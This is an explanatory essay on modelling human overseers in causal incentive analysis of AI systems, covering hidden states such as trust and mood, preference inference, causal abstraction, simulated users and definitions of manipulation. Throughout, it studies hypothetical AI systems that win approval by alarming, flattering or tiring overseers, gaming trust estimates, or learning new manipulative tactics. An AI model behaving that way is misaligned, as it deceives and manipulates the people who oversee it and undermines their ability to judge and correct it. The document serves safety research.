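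Wu and colleagues state the conditions for a more general version of this method. Applied here, those conditions would require that pulse not help predict approval once the analyst knows the report and the mood. The questionnaire answer must depend only on the mood, not on which report the person read. That condition fails if readers of an alarming report tick "alarmed" because they think they ought to be. Each proxy also needs at least as many possible values as the hidden state, so a yes-or-no question and a fast-or-slow pulse can't separate alarm, tiredness and boredom.

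Wu and colleagues use proxies in place of an unmeasured recanting witness. This doesn't contradict the earlier theorem, because the effect they recover excludes only arrows that leave the treatment. They also still assume cross-world independence.

### Following trust over time

Repeated observations give an analyst more evidence about a hidden mental state. In a hidden-state model, the analyst assumes one rule for how the state changes and another for how it affects behaviour, then updates the estimate of the state after each event. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (Yu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) models a driver's trust in a self-driving car this way. Trust ranged from 1 to 7, the scale of a standard questionnaire. The car estimated trust from how it had handled incidents on the road and whether the driver took over.

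For example, suppose the car's model starts with a 50% probability that the driver's trust is high and 50% that it is low. If drivers leave the car in control 90% of the time when trust is high and 40% when trust is low, one incident without a takeover raises the probability of high trust to 69%.

Other researchers have estimated trust from physical signals. Guo and colleagues describe one method that uses brain activity and skin conductance to classify people as trusting or distrusting, and another that uses eye movements. There is little evidence that such models predict behaviour well. For the table-clearing robot, adding trust to the model barely improved its predictions.

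A model can predict accurately even if the hidden variable it calls trust measures something else. Someone who approves work without checking it may trust the system or may be too busy to look. A model fitted only to approvals could combine both causes in one hidden variable. To separate them, the analyst needs a measure that responds to only one, such as the number of requests waiting, which reflects workload. The analyst should also test a model of trust and workload on people it was not fitted to, and compare it with simpler models that leave out one or both.

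Repeated measurement could also distinguish models C and D. If the same overseers read a summary one day and a detailed report another day, some would understand both in model D, but none would in model C. This test assumes that the overseers don't change between the two days and that reading the first document doesn't help them understand the second.

### Changing the state directly

An experimenter can also try to change a mood by other means, for example by having half the overseers do a calming exercise before they read a randomly chosen report. If the exercise works completely, those overseers should approve the alarming report 56% of the time in model A and 76% of the time in model B. The companion-chatbot experiments did not include this step.

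The exercise must affect approval only through alarm. If it also makes people more agreeable, the comparison is biased. The calm it produces must also have the same effects as the calm that follows a plain report. Otherwise the experiment has the same problem as the total cholesterol example.

Another option is to vary parts of the report. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops a form of mediation analysis that avoids combining two incompatible situations and that future trials could test. In the oversight example, researchers could write four versions of a report, with strong or weak evidence and a neutral or frightening tone. The comparison would isolate the effect of mood if tone worked only through mood and evidence didn't affect mood. Strong evidence of a gas leak would fail the second condition because it is frightening in itself.

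Data that can't determine a value may still limit its range. In the example with three kinds of overseer, the share who understand neither version must lie between zero and one third, so the detailed report scores between 83% and 100%. Because this is never worse than the summary, designers can rank the two without knowing which model is right. In the example of models A and B, an experiment that varies only the report leaves the effect through mood anywhere from −0.24 to +0.76, a range too wide to be useful.

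### Preferences and mistakes

Even an analyst who knew what a person would do in every situation might not know what the person wanted. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work, but an analyst who assumed that people act rationally might conclude that the student enjoys losing sleep.

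Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this problem. They write a person's behaviour as

$$\pi = p(R)$$

where R is a reward function that describes what the person wants, and p is a planner that turns those wants into actions, with all the person's biases included. Any R is compatible with any behaviour, because there is always a planner that produces π whatever the person wants. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no preferences.

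Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do with this kind of ambiguity, can lead to absurd answers. For example, the person might want nothing and follow π by rote, or might want only to do exactly what π prescribes. Both explanations take about as long to describe as the behaviour itself. Any sensible explanation also has a counterpart of similar length, in which the person wants the opposite and is systematically bad at getting it. An AI system that served those reversed wants would work against the person.

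The same ambiguity affects judgements about manipulation. If someone buys a product after seeing an advertisement, the advertisement may have changed their preferences, or it may have led them to act against preferences they still hold. Armstrong and Mindermann propose that a system overrides a person's preferences when it puts them in a situation where their behaviour serves those preferences badly. An analyst must know the preferences before applying that definition.

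This result limits what an analyst can say about whether a system's influence harmed people, and about whether a node labelled "preferences" represents preferences or biases. The analyst can still find an incentive to influence clicks or approval, because that incentive depends on how people respond to the system.

One objection is that the argument proves too much. The single law "these events happen" could equally explain the history of the universe, yet physicists use simplicity successfully. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* replies that when two theories always make the same predictions, physicists can use either. But two sets of preferences that predict the same behaviour can still require an AI system to do very different things.

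A better objection is that Armstrong and Mindermann prove only that some absurd explanations are close to the simplest. They conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is more complicated, so it might be the simplest of all. Even then, its mirror image would be almost as simple, and choosing between them would require a further assumption.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that analysts need "normative assumptions", such as which choices count as mistakes. With such assumptions, analysts can learn a good deal from behaviour. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe a model that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. But they note that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour even when people are rational.

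Estimates of what someone wants depend heavily on what the observer assumes about how that person chooses. *Human irrationality* (2021) finds that correctly modelled irrationality can reveal more about what someone wants, while wrongly assuming rationality can give worse estimates than ignoring the behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who are still finding out what they like. If an observer assumes only that a person's average choice approaches the best one, the observer can learn which option is best but not how strongly the person prefers it. With a more specific assumption about how the person learns, the observer can also estimate the strength of the preference.

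Researchers can try to learn people's biases from data instead of assuming them. Shah and colleagues tried this with simulated agents that moved around a grid and had biases such as short-sightedness. They still had to assume that each agent planned the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the agent was close to rational or that they knew its goals in some tasks. Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong one, but the neural network they used for planning introduced errors that outweighed the benefit.

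Stuart Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, explains that the theorem doesn't make preferences unknowable. In the optimistic case, a few labelled examples of biases would let an algorithm interpret everything people have written about their own minds. In the pessimistic case, preferences, beliefs and biases are too entangled for a few labels to separate. Armstrong also expects hidden variables inferred from behaviour alone to be mixtures of all three, so a variable that a modeller names "trust" may not measure trust alone. In a comment on the post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of, since some biases affect one more than the other. This would reduce the number of labels needed, but some would still be necessary.

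### Measurement can change the state

Asking people about a feeling may change it. There is little direct evidence of this for people who oversee AI systems, but the vigilance experiments make it plausible. If a telephone call can restore an observer's attention, a pop-up question about how tired they feel might too.

Suppose that asking overseers to rate their alarm halves the effect of that alarm on approval. They would then approve the alarming report 66% of the time and the plain report 68% of the time. An analyst who studied only those overseers would conclude that the system should write plain reports, even though overseers who weren't asked would still approve alarming ones more often.

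Organisations can check whether questioning overseers changes their decisions by questioning a random subset and comparing their approval rates with those of the rest. Sensors that record pulse or eye movements interrupt people less, but people who know they are being monitored may still behave differently.

### Measurement can help the system exploit it

A measured state is also useful to the AI system. In the tiredness example, guessing the overseer's state from the morning's result raises the system's average afternoon reward from 0.40 to 0.41. If the system could read a perfect tiredness sensor, it would earn 0.45, a gain five times as large.

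The danger is greater if the measurement becomes part of the system's objective. Yu and colleagues wanted to prevent drivers from losing trust in the car, so in one example they required the car's estimate on arrival to give at least a 50% probability that the driver's trust was 6 or higher. The car chose its route to maximise the chance of meeting all its requirements. A planner with that goal could gain by choosing roads with only easy incidents, which would raise its estimate of trust without showing whether the car deserved that trust. Similarly, a system penalised for alarming people could learn to make them report feeling calm.

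Designers can reduce both risks by keeping measurements of overseers out of the system's inputs and reward, and using them only to audit its behaviour. But a company that repeatedly discards models whose overseers report alarm is still selecting for low reports of alarm, whether the remaining models frighten people less or are better at hiding that fear.

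## How detailed must a model of the human be?

Hidden mental states are hard to measure, so an analyst has good reason to include as few as possible. A model of an overseer is detailed enough if the analyst would reach the same answers with it as with a full model. In incentive analysis, the questions are about the effects of interventions. For example, the analyst might ask what would happen to approval if the system wrote a different report, or if the overseer were more or less alarmed.

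A simpler model that passes this test is a causal abstraction. *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), which supplies several of the standard definitions, presents the aim as letting modellers think at a high level while staying faithful to a more detailed model. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) explains the test as a comparison of two routes. On one route, the analyst makes a change in the detailed model, works out the result and then summarises it. On the other, the analyst translates the change into the simple model's terms and works out the result there. The simple model passes if both routes lead to the same answer for every change under consideration:

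$$\tau\big(M_L(i)\big) = M_H\big(\omega(i)\big)$$

Here M_L is the detailed model, M_H is the simple one and i is the change. The function τ summarises the detailed result, and ω translates the change.

### When merging is safe

*Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives an example where a simpler model is enough. If political advertisements affect every voter in a group equally, a model can replace those voters with one node for the group's total votes and lose nothing. The same would be true of reviewers who all respond to a report in the same way, if only the number of approvals mattered.

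Merging LDL and HDL into total cholesterol fails because the two have opposite effects on heart disease, as *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) points out. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) states more generally that a merger fails if it treats two values as the same when they have different effects on later variables.

The anxious overseer from an earlier example breaks this condition, because anxiety narrows the gap in approval between careful and careless reports. Suppose half of all overseers are anxious, and an analyst merges the two moods into one average overseer, who approves 67% of careful reports and 47% of careless ones. If the system can neither affect nor detect the mood, these figures are enough to predict correctly that it will write careful reports, since a careful report earns it 0.52 after subtracting 0.15 for the extra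 work, and a careless one earns 0.47. But the merged model can't represent a plan to make overseers anxious and then write a careless report, which earns 0.56.

How detailed a model of the human must be therefore depends on what the AI system can do and observe. A model that is adequate for a text-only chatbot may become inadequate when the chatbot gains a voice or a memory of past conversations.

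Nobody has the detailed model of a person that the test requires. In practice, an analyst can only compare a simple model with a somewhat richer one, or with experiments on real people.

### When more detail hides the incentive

A more detailed model isn't always safer. The actor-critic systems that Christiano raised are the clearest example, and *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* analyses the simplest version. The actor's action changes the state of the world, which determines the reward. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction of that reward, and the critic's utility increases with the accuracy of the prediction.

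Suppose an analyst draws the actor and the critic as separate agents and applies the single-agent path test to each. The actor can affect the state, but its only source of utility is the critic's prediction, and no path runs from the state to that prediction. The state affects the critic's utility through the reward, but the critic's decision can't affect the state. By this test, neither agent has an incentive to influence the state. In the coarser diagram, which treats the two as one agent with the reward as its utility, the same test shows an incentive to influence the state.

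The coarser diagram predicts the behaviour correctly. The most accurate critic gives each action its expected reward:

$$q(a) = s_a r_1 + (1 - s_a)\, r_0$$

where s_a is the probability that action a leads to state 1 rather than state 0, and r_1 and r_0 are the chances of a reward in those states. Suppose, with invented numbers, that action A leads to state 1 20% of the time and action B 70% of the time, and that the chance of a reward is 90% in state 1 and 10% in state 0. The critic scores A at 0.26 and B at 0.66, so the actor chooses B. If designers swap the two rewards, the critic learns new scores of 0.74 and 0.34, and the actor switches to A. The actor pursues the reward without ever receiving it. The single-agent test misses this because it holds the critic's scores fixed, whereas a real critic revises them when the world changes.

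The same thing could happen when the environment includes a person. Developers often train a language model with scores from a reward model, which predicts how people would rate each answer. In a detailed diagram, the overseer's alarm may have no path to that score. But if developers keep retraining the reward model on overseers' real approvals, training will tend to optimize the two models together for approval, and alarm does have a path to approval. A careful analyst would run the path test at more than one level of detail and investigate any incentive that a valid diagram shows.

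*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* proves that, under certain conditions, a merged node is an agent in any meaningful sense only if at least one of its parts adapts to the rest of the system.

Two agents who share a goal are also not always equivalent to one agent. In another example from the paper, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each gains 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if their choices differ. A single agent making both choices would always choose 1 for both. Two separate agents can get stuck at 0, because neither gains by switching alone. Two reviewers who want the same thing may therefore still need to be modeled as two nodes.

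### A thousand voters as five countries

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* also tests how well a few merged agents can stand in for many people. In a simulation, 1,000 citizens of five countries vote on how much their country should pollute. Each citizen benefits from some national pollution but is harmed by the world total. The researchers changed how much citizens valued pollution, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated the resulting votes. They then tried to predict each country's pollution with a model of only five agents, one for each country. They trained a neural network to translate changes in citizens' preferences into changes in a country's preferences.

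| Voting rule | Error of the five-agent model | Error of the baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The baseline always predicts the pollution that would occur if nobody's preferences changed. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, and each country picks the level with the highest total benefit for its citizens. The citizens' preferences add up to a function of the same form, so each country behaves exactly like one agent. Under the random dictator rule, one randomly chosen citizen decides for each country, so the outcome depends on who is chosen, and the five-agent model does worse than the baseline.

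The simulation is a proof of concept that favours simplicity over realism, but it suggests that the detail needed to model a panel of overseers depends on how the panel makes decisions. A single "overseer" node may work well for a panel that follows its median member, but if an organisation sends each report to one random reviewer, the model probably needs a node for which reviewer gets it.

The errors in the table are averages over randomly chosen changes. Averaging is a reasonable way to judge a forecast but a poor way to judge a model for incentive analysis, because training favours the tactics that earn the most reward, however rare they are.

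### How wrong can the model be?

The same worry arises when a system uses people's behavior to infer what they want, because it needs a model of how people act on their wants. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked how much an error in that model distorts the inferred reward.

Hong and colleagues first show that a nearly correct model of the human can still lead to a badly wrong inferred reward. They consider tasks in which people choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how far to turn a wheel. For any assumed model and any set of observed actions, they construct a "true" human who behaves as closely to the model as one likes in every situation and is most likely to take the observed actions. Yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. The construction changes the human's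 behaviour only at the exact actions in the data. Such a person might favour turning the wheel by exactly 31.7 degrees but not by 31.6, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

Their second result rules out such people by assumption and gives a much better guarantee:

$$E\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; E\big[D_{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

θ* is the true reward and θ̃ is the inferred one. D_KL measures how far the assumed behaviour, π̃, is from the true behaviour, π*. If the model's error halves, the largest possible average error in the reward halves too. The constant c comes from the assumption, called strong log-concavity, which roughly means that once an action has become less attractive as some reward rises, it can't become more attractive again as that reward rises further. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't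 switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that breaks this assumption, but in their experiments, which included data from real people, small errors in the human model didn't cause large errors in the reward.

The guarantee assumes that only one reward best explains the data, which sets aside the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann identified. It also averages the model's error over situations that people reach through their own behaviour, so it does not cover new situations that a system steers them into. Finally, Hong and colleagues note that in some environments, even a small error in the inferred reward can have large consequences.

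### Covering what an evaluator might believe

If nobody can find the exact model of a person, a broader one may be enough. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) develops this idea for people who misread what an AI system did. It cites an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching on video sometimes rewarded the hand when it was only in front of the ball. An analyst who knew that these people believed the hand was grasping the ball could interpret their reward as approval of grasping.

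In the formal model, a person judges behaviour by its features:

$$\text{true value} = \sum_\omega \lambda_\omega R_\omega, \qquad \text{feedback} = \sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega R_\omega$$

where R_ω is how much the person values feature ω, λ_ω is how strongly the feature is present, and ε_ω is how strongly the person believes it is present. With enough varied feedback, an analyst who knows λ and ε can work out R, and then the true value.

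One example involves four pieces of computer code. One has a security flaw that the evaluator misses, and the others have no such flaw. The feedback is therefore consistent with both an evaluator who likes security flaws and one who hates them. A system trained on the assumption that the evaluator likes flaws would learn to add them. Adding a fifth piece, in which the evaluator does notice a flaw, removes the ambiguity even though the evaluator still misses the first one.

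Lang and Forré say that a model "covers" the true one if it can reproduce every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows. They prove that a covering model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one. But if the feedback removes all the ambiguity from the covering model, the analyst recovers the person's values without knowing the true model. An analyst who is unsure which features matter can therefore include too many and make up for it with more feedback.

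They tentatively suggest, but don't test, building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, because a linear translation from that model's features to the person's would be enough. The method offers no guarantee if the large model lacks a feature that the person responds to, and it is harder to say whether any model could include every such feature.

### Learned models of people

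Another option is to train a model on so much human behaviour that nobody has to choose its variables. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents one such model, Centaur. The researchers trained the language model Llama 3.1 70B on data from 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices.

Centaur assigned a geometric mean probability of about 64% to the choice a new participant actually made next, given what they had done so far. Specialised psychological models assigned 57%, and the original Llama 56%. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also did well on tasks outside its training data, such as a set of logic problems and a familiar task with a new cover story.

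Predicting someone's next choice is easier than simulating the person. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a game in which one of two options pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the odds swap halfway through. A model that always predicts a repeat of the player's last choice is right most of the time, but if it plays the game itself, it may never change options after the swap. When Centaur played alone, it adapted only weakly, and in some runs it never switched. It also made far more errors than people did on a card-sorting test it hadn't been trained on.

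The two teams disagree about how Centaur behaves on a task that measures how people explore unfamiliar options. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur scored about as well as people and explored in a similar way. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur did not explore more when it had more turns left, although the task was designed to show that effect.

For incentive analysis, the simulation matters more than the prediction. An analyst wants to know what an overseer would do over many steps with a system that behaves in new ways, and there is no record of a real person's choices to correct the model along the way.

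Critics also object that Centaur doesn't explain behaviour. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanisms. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) discusses a task that separates planning from simple trial and error. Centaur reproduces the mixture of strategies that people use, but has no explicit mechanism for planning. Namazova and colleagues point out that a simulator can be useful without such mechanisms. But the path test needs labelled variables. An analyst can't use Centaur to predict what an overseer would do if their alarm stayed at zero unless someone first finds a variable inside the model that represents alarm.

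Other evidence favours Centaur. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed theories by running experiments on participants simulated by Centaur. The researchers then tested the theories on ten human experiments that the agents hadn't seen, and concluded that such theories can generalise to people. Centaur may therefore be a good source of hypotheses even if it can't reliably replace human participants.

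### Simulated people under persuasion

Developers can also ask an ordinary language model to play the user. This is inexpensive, but in several 2026 comparisons simulated users often responded differently from real ones, which makes them less reliable for checking whether a system manipulates people. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) found significant differences between where people and language models clicked on real websites and apps, which is a problem for using simulated users to test a recommender that is rewarded for clicks.

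*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their view and publicly acknowledge replies that succeed. Eight language models judged 3,016 pairs of replies, one successful and one not, seeing each reply separately. They were wrong about which reply had succeeded 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The models agreed with one another much more than with people, so a panel of several models wouldn't fix the problem.

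The models also seemed to underestimate how much emotional appeals persuade people. Purely emotional replies persuaded 42% of the real people who received them but only 24% of the simulated people. This comparison uses only about 60 replies, because hardly anyone relied on emotion alone. If the difference is real, developers who test a chatbot on simulated users will tend to miss emotional tactics that work on real users.

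*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared 391 British participants with individually matched simulations. Each participant gave an opinion on three topics, such as universal basic income, before and after reading three comments on each. When six language models were given a participant's real starting opinion, five showed no overall bias in predicting the final one. Their predictions for individuals were still off by an average of 0.64 to 0.82 points on a five-point scale. When the models had to generate the starting opinions from a description of the person, all six failed.

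The simulated people also changed their minds more often than real people, but by smaller amounts, and they held too many neutral opinions. A safeguard tuned on them might work for many small shifts in opinion but not for a few large ones. Pohl and colleagues warn that errors could build up in longer simulations, where each round starts from the opinions the last one produced.

Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, identify a fundamental problem for the abstraction test. In a real experiment, giving someone a different report doesn't change who they were beforehand. But when a language model simulates a person, changing the report can also change the person, because the model infers who to simulate from the whole prompt, including the report.

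Suppose half of overseers are lenient and approve 80% of reports, the other half are strict and approve 50%, and tone has no effect on either group. A real experiment would find 65% approval for both plain and alarming reports. But if the model simulates a lenient overseer 70% of the time after an alarming report and 30% of the time after a plain one, approval would be 71% for alarming reports and 59% for plain ones, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that an alarming tone raises approval by 12 points.

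Lin and colleagues tested for this drift by asking simulated users about traits that an experiment shouldn't change, such as race, and found it in several families of models. Adding relevant details to the description of the user reduced the bias, but adding less relevant ones sometimes made it worse.

Simulated users can still help an analyst find tactics to test on real people. A tactic that fails on simulated users may work on a real overseer, so such a failure is not a good reason to delete an arrow from a diagram.

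### What to add to the diagram

An analyst who draws the diagram by hand can start with a simple model of the person and add structure only where merging would fail the abstraction test. The table lists the main additions.

| Feature of the person | Addition | Arrows and functions it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | A node for each relevant emotion, separate from belief | From the system's output to the emotion, and from the emotion to approval, with a function that lets emotion change how much quality counts |
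| Fatigue | A node for attention at each time step | From earlier attention, workload and rest to present attention, and from there to how carefully the overseer checks |
| Trust | A node for trust at each time step, and another for habit | From past results to trust and from past approvals to habit, then from both to later checking, over the whole period that training rewards |
| Motive | A node for the overseer's stake in the result | From the stake to belief and to approval, and from the system's decision to the stake if the system can change it |
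| User type | A node for type, or for a changing state if susceptibility is temporary | From the type to the user's response and to anything the system observes |
| Group | A decision node for each reviewer | Links from each verdict to the reviewers who see it, from a superior's wishes to each verdict, and from expected checks by colleagues to each reviewer's effort |

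## Can any finite model rule out every route?

Emotion, fatigue, trust and the other additions to the diagram all answer weaknesses that somebody has already noticed. An analyst who includes every one of them may still worry that an AI system could win approval through something that isn't on the list. The argument that no finite model can settle this worry has four premises:

1. The path test is complete only relative to its graph.
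2. To clear a system, an analyst therefore needs a graph with every mediator through which the system could influence the person.
3. Human psychology offers routes that nobody has listed.
4. A capable system may find them.

The first premise is part of the theorem, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that an analyst must already know the causal relationships. The second is false as stated. The third and fourth are probably true, but without the second they support only a narrower conclusion.

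### Strategies that nobody foresees

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an early version of the argument in *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015). He calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain if people can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds or predict precisely what it can and can't do. For example, a chess novice can't foresee a strong program's moves, but knows that it won't knock over the pieces.

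In the strong form, the agent uses facts that people don't know, so they wouldn't recognise a winning strategy even if they saw it in advance. Yudkowsky imagines someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. This person might understand a plan to run river water over nearby surfaces, but not a sketch of an air conditioner.

The agent doesn't have to be cleverer than people. Yudkowsky notes that it might be less competent overall but search among strategies that people find hard to think about. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained was a small model, but it learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users whose profiles listed red as a colour they liked.

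Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes what happens when designers forbid bad strategies one at a time. In its example, an AI built to make people happy is penalised for giving them heroin, so it turns to cocaine. The designers penalise every drug they can list, and it starts researching a new one. After further patches, it plans to pay people to administer heroin, and then to run an advertising campaign for voluntary use. The article predicts this pattern when a system searches for whatever achieves its goal, the domain is too rich for designers to describe every similar strategy, and they can't specify exactly what they value.

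The same could happen with an overseer. Suppose an alarming report wins approval 76% of the time, a flattering one 74%, an exhaustingly long one 71% and a plain one 68%. If designers penalise alarming reports, the AI will produce flattering ones, and if they then penalise flattery, it will produce exhaustingly long ones.

With these invented numbers, the problem also seems limited, because designers have to block only the tactics that beat honest work. If overseers became better at recognising good reports and approved a plain one 75% of the time, blocking alarm would be enough. But that wouldn't help if the system could add flattery to a good report and win approval more often than with either alone.

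In the comments on the article, Paul Christiano agrees that maximising a goal minus a list of penalties looks hopeless, but doubts that anyone sensible will build such a system. The reply is that even systems designed around human approval will probably end up maximising something over a rich set of options. Recommenders trained for clicks already come close to doing this.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy treats uncontainability as one of many impossibility results about AI. A related result, Rice's theorem, states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will show a particular non-trivial behaviour. People can still prove things about particular programs, and the path test always gives an answer for a finite graph. Analysts are held back here by a lack of knowledge about people, which Rice's theorem doesn't address.

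### One node for the whole person

The second premise is too strong. An analyst can safely leave out a mediator if an arrow replaces it, as in latent projection, and a single node can ensure that no arrow is missing.

In their 2024 paper on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues use one variable, θ, for everything in a person's cognitive state that affects how they evaluate what the system does. This covers beliefs, moods, preferences and any factors psychologists have yet to discover. If a diagram has an arrow from the system's decision to θ and another from θ to the reward, the analyst can't overlook a route through that person's mind. The diagram would still need separate nodes for other people and for later occasions.

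A more detailed finite model also exists in principle, because a brain is finite, but nobody could use it. If approval depended on just 30 yes-or-no features of an overseer, a full table of approval probabilities would have more than a billion entries. The model's graph might not be informative either. If it had a node for every neuron, a report would probably affect approval through a vast number of them, and the graph wouldn't show which carried good reasons and which carried panic.

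Practical lists are much shorter. *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulation in conversations with language models, defines 15 strategies in three groups. The first group distorts or conceals information, the second exploits emotions and psychological vulnerabilities, and the third involves covert strategic intentions and adversarial tactics. A stream of honest requests that wears an overseer down doesn't fit easily into the first two groups, and fits the third only if the system sends the requests strategically. This example supports the third premise, though it doesn't prove that every list will have gaps.

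Formal results offer some support for the fourth. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that keeps performing well as its environment changes must have learned a causal model of that environment. Their proof covers only tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't affect anything in the environment that in turn affects its reward, so it excludes cases where the agent earns reward by influencing an overseer. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) extended the result to agents whose actions affect their environment in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*.

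These theorems describe agents that adapt to a wide range of changes. A real system might adapt to only a few, and if so, it needn't have learned a full model of its overseers. Even without one, it may find a new tactic by trial and error.

The same results suggest a way to look for missing arrows. Richens and Everitt recovered the causal structure behind synthetic data by watching how an agent's policy changed as its environment changed. An analyst could similarly vary overseers' working hours and see whether the system's reports change. If they do, the hours probably belong in the diagram, but the analyst still has to think of varying them.

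### Missing nothing or telling good from bad

The problem with a single node is that it flags nearly every useful system. In their 2023 paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues discuss proposals to treat all intentional influence as manipulative, whether or not it does harm. They object that this would condemn a system that orders mathematics exercises to help students learn. People can also consent to influence, for example by asking a recommender to get them to study more.

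Suppose a tutoring chatbot earns its reward from students' ratings. It can raise its ratings by explaining well, by flattering students or by some tactic nobody has thought of. The table shows what the path test would find with three sets of nodes, assuming the second diagram has no direct arrow from the chatbot's messages to the rating.

| Nodes for the student | Explaining well | Flattery | Unknown tactic |
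|---|---|---|---|
| Whole mental state | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| Understanding and mood | Flagged under understanding | Flagged under mood | Missed |
| Understanding, mood and everything else | Flagged under understanding | Flagged under mood | Flagged under everything else |

The third diagram omits nothing and still separates good explanations from flattery. Designers who use it can list the few routes they permit instead of every manipulative tactic. A path-specific objective could then reward the chatbot only for ratings that come through understanding. Arbital similarly recommends keeping AI systems in general within strategies that people have actively approved.

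Under this approach, "everything else" will nearly always lie on a path to the rating, so a warning about it gives designers very little information. The chatbot also loses its reward for harmless encouragement. And a permitted node can still contain bad routes. A history tutor, for example, could give students a firm grasp of one side of a dispute by never mentioning the other. To detect that, the analyst would have to split understanding into finer nodes and decide which to permit.

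Each such decision is a value judgement. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues points out that changing the story behind an example, without changing its mathematics, can make the same influence seem desirable instead of sinister. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that researchers disagree about how to distinguish harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

Carroll and colleagues propose a rule that would avoid much of this judgement. It lets a system influence someone only if every version of that person would rate the result at least as highly as if the system had done nothing:

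$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta$$

Here π is the system's policy, π_noop is the policy of doing nothing, and EU_θ is the expected total reward as judged by the person in cognitive state θ. The rule would allow lessons that students would approve of both before and after taking them. But if a person's judgments in different states disagree enough, doing nothing may be the only policy the rule allows. The rule also brings back the problem of completeness, because designers would need to know every cognitive state the person could reach and what the person would want in each.

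### Concepts that don't match

An AI system may also use different concepts from the analyst's. Carroll and colleagues warned in 2023 that a system might draw no boundary between a person's preferences, the person's beliefs and the system itself. Its planning might then influence someone's mental state without looking like an attempt to do so. Translating reliably between the system's concepts and human ones could be computationally infeasible or even impossible.

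For example, a system might learn a single feature that is high when an overseer is slightly tired, faces a deadline and has just read three good reports. That feature could predict approval very well, but it wouldn't correspond to fatigue, stake or trust alone.

This mismatch affects the path test less than one might expect, because the test concerns causes and effects in the world. If the diagram has nodes for fatigue, stake and trust, and all the right arrows, the test gives correct results however the system represents them. The mismatch matters more if designers search the system's internals for signs of manipulation, or rely on the system's own concept of "mood" to hold mood fixed.

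Some evidence suggests that AI systems learn concepts people would recognise. Carroll and colleagues cite capture-the-flag agents whose internal activity tracked the status of the flag. They also cite language models that learned to represent the state of a board after training only on transcripts of games, though a board position is much easier to define than a mood.

### Defining manipulation by a boundary

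Another way to avoid listing tactics is to define manipulation as a breach of the boundary around a person. A reader suggested this in the comments on the post by Ward and colleagues, drawing on work by the researcher Andrew Critch. In this proposal, a "membrane" that includes the person's skin and their interpretation of what they perceive separates their inner state from the environment. The environment affects the inner state only through the membrane.

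In causal modelling, such a membrane is called a Markov blanket. The condition is

$$P(H_{t+1} \mid H_t, M_t, E_t) = P(H_{t+1} \mid H_t, M_t)$$

where H is the person's inner state, M is the membrane, E is the environment and t is time. It means that anyone who knows the present state of the person and the membrane learns nothing more about the person's next state from the environment. The commenter defines irresistible manipulation as influence that gets past the membrane. By analogy, a bacterium controls what enters through the channels in its membrane, but not something that stabs through it.

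If this definition worked, a single condition would cover every tactic, including undiscovered ones. One of the post's authors replied that any information a person receives changes their brain. In this view, it is hard to define the membrane so that covert influence through the eyes and ears counts as bypassing it but other information does not.

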